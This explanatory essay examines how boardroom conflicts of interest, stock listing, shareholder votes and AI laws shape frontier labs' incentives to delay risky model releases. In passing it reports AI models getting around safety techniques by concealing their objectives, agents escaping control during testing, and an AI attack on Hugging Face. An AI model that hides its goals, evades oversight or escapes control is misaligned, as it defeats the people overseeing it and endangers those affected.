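A director with a personal interest in a deal is supposed to disclose that interest to the rest of the board and recuse themselves, which means leaving the discussion and not voting. In Delaware, where Anthropic and Meta are incorporated, a court is much less likely to overturn a deal if directors with no personal interest in it knew the facts and approved it.

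Recusal works only if the other directors know about the interest. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman from OpenAI in 2023, said he hadn't told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, according to Fortune (2024). He gave up control of the fund in April 2024. Toner also said he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. She had reason to justify a decision that went badly for her, but Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026) reports a similar complaint from some of the directors who voted with her, who felt they couldn't judge how Altman might profit from OpenAI's deals.

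The best-documented example since then involves Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman invested $375 million in 2021. In a letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited reports that he had proposed OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion. The deal would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its earlier value. OpenAI would have received only about 1.4% of the company, but the new price would have raised the paper value of existing shares, including Altman's.

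OpenAI refused to invest in Helion. However, it took rights to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, and Helion used that agreement to attract other investors, according to Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment* (2026). Altman's stake in Helion therefore still benefited from OpenAI's business.

The link between an executive's personal holdings and safety is indirect. A chief executive who owns part of a power supplier profits when the lab builds more data centres, and a lab with more data centres has larger bills to pay while a release is delayed. No public evidence connects Altman's holdings to the timing of a release.

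Recusal also works badly when colleagues share a financial interest. In its letter, the committee notes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, holds stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund. If Altman recused himself from a decision about one of those start-ups and left it to Brockman, Brockman would also stand to profit.

Directors from investment firms have a different problem, because their firms may own shares in a competitor. Marc Andreessen sits on Meta's board, and his firm, a16z, co-led OpenAI's March 2026 funding round. He has good reason to recuse himself when Meta discusses competing with OpenAI, but companies rarely announce recusals. Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, resigned from OpenAI's board in 2023 to avoid conflicts with his AI investments.

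| Company | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its prospectus describes deals with insiders and large investors | Whether a director has ever withdrawn from a release decision |
| OpenAI | A board committee reviews directors' and officers' conflicts | The committee's procedures and findings |
| Google and Meta | Annual filings list significant deals with insiders | Whether directors withdraw from discussions about rival labs |
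| SpaceX | Musk may run competing businesses and take opportunities elsewhere | Final terms of joint projects with Tesla, unsettled in June 2026 |

The House committee asked OpenAI for its conflict policies and for a briefing by May 22. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expects a listing to bring closer scrutiny of Altman's portfolio. A company that files confidentially must publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts marketing its shares, so OpenAI has delayed that disclosure by postponing its offering.

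Even perfect disclosure would leave a large gap, because conflict rules deal mainly with transactions, such as a purchase from a director's own company. Company law doesn't usually treat a director's shares in the lab itself as a conflict, because they give the director the same interest as other shareholders. Yet those shares make delaying a model expensive for the director. If Anthropic required every director who owns its stock to withdraw from release decisions, both Amodeis would have to withdraw, and perhaps most of the other directors too, since listed companies commonly pay directors partly in shares. Anthropic's trustees are supposed to have no financial interest, but they don't vote on ordinary releases.

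### What changes when a lab goes public

Since November, Anthropic has had to publish regular financial results, describe its main risks and report certain major events promptly. It must also disclose most deals worth more than $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest. Investors can sue over misleading statements.

These duties can help safety by forcing a lab to describe dangers it would rather not publicize. About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus cover risks. According to Nolan, the company disclosed that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, victims would depend on Anthropic's own assets,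 and the limit on shareholders' losses would matter more.

However, a company generally has to tell investors only what is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor's decision. California says OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If OpenAI had been publicly listed, it would probably have had to disclose the attack on Hugging Face, but perhaps not a brief escape that cost nothing. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* that an omission breaks the main rule against securities fraud only if it makes something the company said misleading.

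In 2024 Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit over how it disclosed a privacy flaw. Google had found in 2018 that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Alphabet then told investors in its next quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. The settlement gives Alphabet an incentive to report known problems, although the company takes in that much revenue in about eight hours.

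The threat of lawsuits also encourages cautious wording. A company can protect itself by warning that almost anything could happen, but then readers can't tell which dangers worry its engineers most. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, which obscures who would be responsible for a disaster.

Reporting results regularly also adds pressure to meet forecasts. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by not publishing its own forecasts, though analysts would still publish theirs. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly". There is little precedent, because the other listed public benefit corporations, such as Warby Parker and Lemonade, are far smaller.

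Listing on a stock exchange probably does more to make a lab honest about the dangers it knows of than to make it reduce them. Shareholders can sue over a fall in the share price after a misleading statement, but that claim isn't available to people harmed by the model.

#### Bank research

In 2003 ten large banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges that their stock analysts had published biased research to win deals. Regulators now bar bankers from directing analysts' research or setting their pay, and bar analysts from helping to pitch for deals. Underwriters' analysts also customarily wait 25 days after an offering before publishing, so their first reports on Anthropic should appear in mid-December.

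The separation makes it easier for an analyst at Goldman Sachs or Morgan Stanley to write that a Claude model is unsafe, but it doesn't give the analyst access to Anthropic's tests or a reason to weigh harm that would never affect the share price.

### What shareholders can do at Google, Meta and SpaceX

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and SpaceX are ordinary listed companies, with no stated public purpose to balance against profit. Their directors could still delay releasing a dangerous model, because courts rarely second-guess business decisions. But shareholders who wanted a delay would have to persuade the founders.

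Founder control is also becoming more common. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Investors often dislike the arrangement but buy the shares anyway.

#### SpaceX

SpaceX gives its shareholders the least influence. Musk holds about 82.4% of the votes, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). To put a proposal to a vote, a shareholder generally must have held 3% of the voting shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price, for six months. The shareholder must also seek support from holders of at least 67% of the voting power. All shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18%, so one who wanted a safety report on Grok, xAI's model, would have to ask Musk for his vote.

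Suing is difficult too. A lawsuit on the company's behalf also requires 3% of its shares, and the shareholder must prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. Careless approval of a risky model wouldn't be enough. Investors who say SpaceX misled them must generally go to arbitration, a private process with no jury, and can't bring a class action. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) describes the result as securities litigation without class actions. That matters because someone who has lost $2,000 can rarely afford to sue alone. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who calls the system "a rigged fight for the shareholders".

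#### Votes on AI at Alphabet and Meta

Shareholders at Alphabet and Meta can get proposals onto the ballot much more easily. Most of these proposals are advisory, so the board could ignore them even if they passed. The table gives the results of five AI proposals from 2026. Alphabet's figures come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) and Meta's from its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The last column estimates support without the ten-vote shares, assuming their holders opposed every proposal.

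| Proposal | Votes for | Votes against | Support | Support without ten-vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: report on oversight of AI data | 1,511 million | 10,807 million | 12% | 38% |
| Alphabet: report on AI misinformation | 1,146 million | 11,180 million | 9% | 29% |
| Alphabet: make the audit committee responsible for AI | 461 million | 11,863 million | 4% | 12% |
| Meta: report on oversight of AI data | 504 million | 4,447 million | 10% | 33% |
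| Meta: assess chatbots' effect on data protection | 328 million | 4,629 million | 7% | 21% |

All five proposals would have failed even without the founders' votes. An estimated 96% of Alphabet's other votes supported giving every share one vote, but holders of the ten-vote shares defeated that proposal. Most outside shareholders want more power, but they haven't shown that they would use it to demand stricter oversight of AI. None of the five proposals was about delaying or withholding a model, so we can't tell from these votes whether shareholders would support that.

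Shareholder support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta has also fallen. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) found that it averaged 7.6% in 2026, down from 21.4% in 2024. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, thinks shareholders are reluctant to overrule a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution. The mix of proposals has changed, so the lower average doesn't necessarily mean investors care less about AI.

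Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which manages about $2.3 trillion, voted for the AI data proposal at Meta, according to Universal Asset Owners' *UAO Daily Brief* (2026). The fund owns shares in companies around the world, so it is close to being the kind of diversified investor that should care about harm to other businesses. But it couldn't outvote Zuckerberg, who controls about 61% of Meta's votes.

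A proposal can influence a company without passing. Alphabet opposed the audit committee proposal partly because it had created a separate Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. But that committee met only once that year, and Alphabet may have created it for reasons other than the proposal.

### Laws that apply whatever investors want

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act impose duties on developers of the most powerful models, and shareholders can't vote to exempt a lab from these laws. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

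| | SB 53, as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Safety plan | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Assess and reduce severe risks, and document the work for regulators |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
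| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on severe risks | Relies on the state's general law | Covered by the EU's general whistleblower rules |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Neither American law requires a lab to get permission before releasing a model. Labs write their own safety plans under SB 53, so a lab may be legally safer following a weak plan than breaking a strict one. The European Commission has more power, because it can require a lab to restrict or withdraw a model. A voluntary code explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

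According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, and Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. The attack was the most serious incident of the law's first year. The likely reason for the gap is the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which covers loss of control only when someone dies or is injured. The definition's clause on models that deceive their developers also excludes some behaviour during tests. California's legislators had already dropped safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying, according to Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. In August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

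#### Fines compared with revenue

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns about $184 million in revenue a day.

| Amount | Time Anthropic takes to bring it in |
|---|---|
| One SB 53 fine: $1 million | 8 minutes |
| One later RAISE Act fine: $3 million | 23 minutes |
| 90-day delay that loses 10% of sales: $1.7 billion | 9 days |
| Largest EU fine on a year at this rate: $2.0 billion | 11 days |

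A lab that cared only about money would not accept a delay costing $1.7 billion to avoid a $1 million fine. The maximum European fine is larger than the cost of this delay, but waiting would be cheaper only if the lab expected a more than four-in-five chance of paying the full amount. For Alphabet, 3% of 2025 revenue is about $12 billion, which any board would take seriously. The Commission bases fines on the previous year's revenue, so a fast-growing lab would pay a smaller share of its current revenue.

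These figures leave out other effects of the American laws. Prosecutors, journalists and customers can compare a lab's published safety plan with its conduct. This makes it easier to prove deception of the kind California alleges in the lawsuit described in Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Losing customers' trust could also cost a lab far more than the fine.

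#### Employees who speak up

Regulators can't check whether a lab followed its plan unless someone tells them what the lab did. Employees are often the only people who know, and many own shares that would fall in value if they revealed a serious problem. Until May 2024, OpenAI also threatened in its exit agreements to take back equity that departing staff had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists exposed it.

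SB 53 bars labs from punishing covered employees who tell the authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents are covered, so a sales engineer who learned that Anthropic had skipped a test would have to rely on other laws. Large labs must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

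Once a lab is listed on a stock market, federal law protects its employees if they report suspected fraud on shareholders. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, can also pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. An award could make up for what an employee's shares lose, but only if the company broke securities law. These rules don't help an employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release if the company has accurately described the danger to investors.
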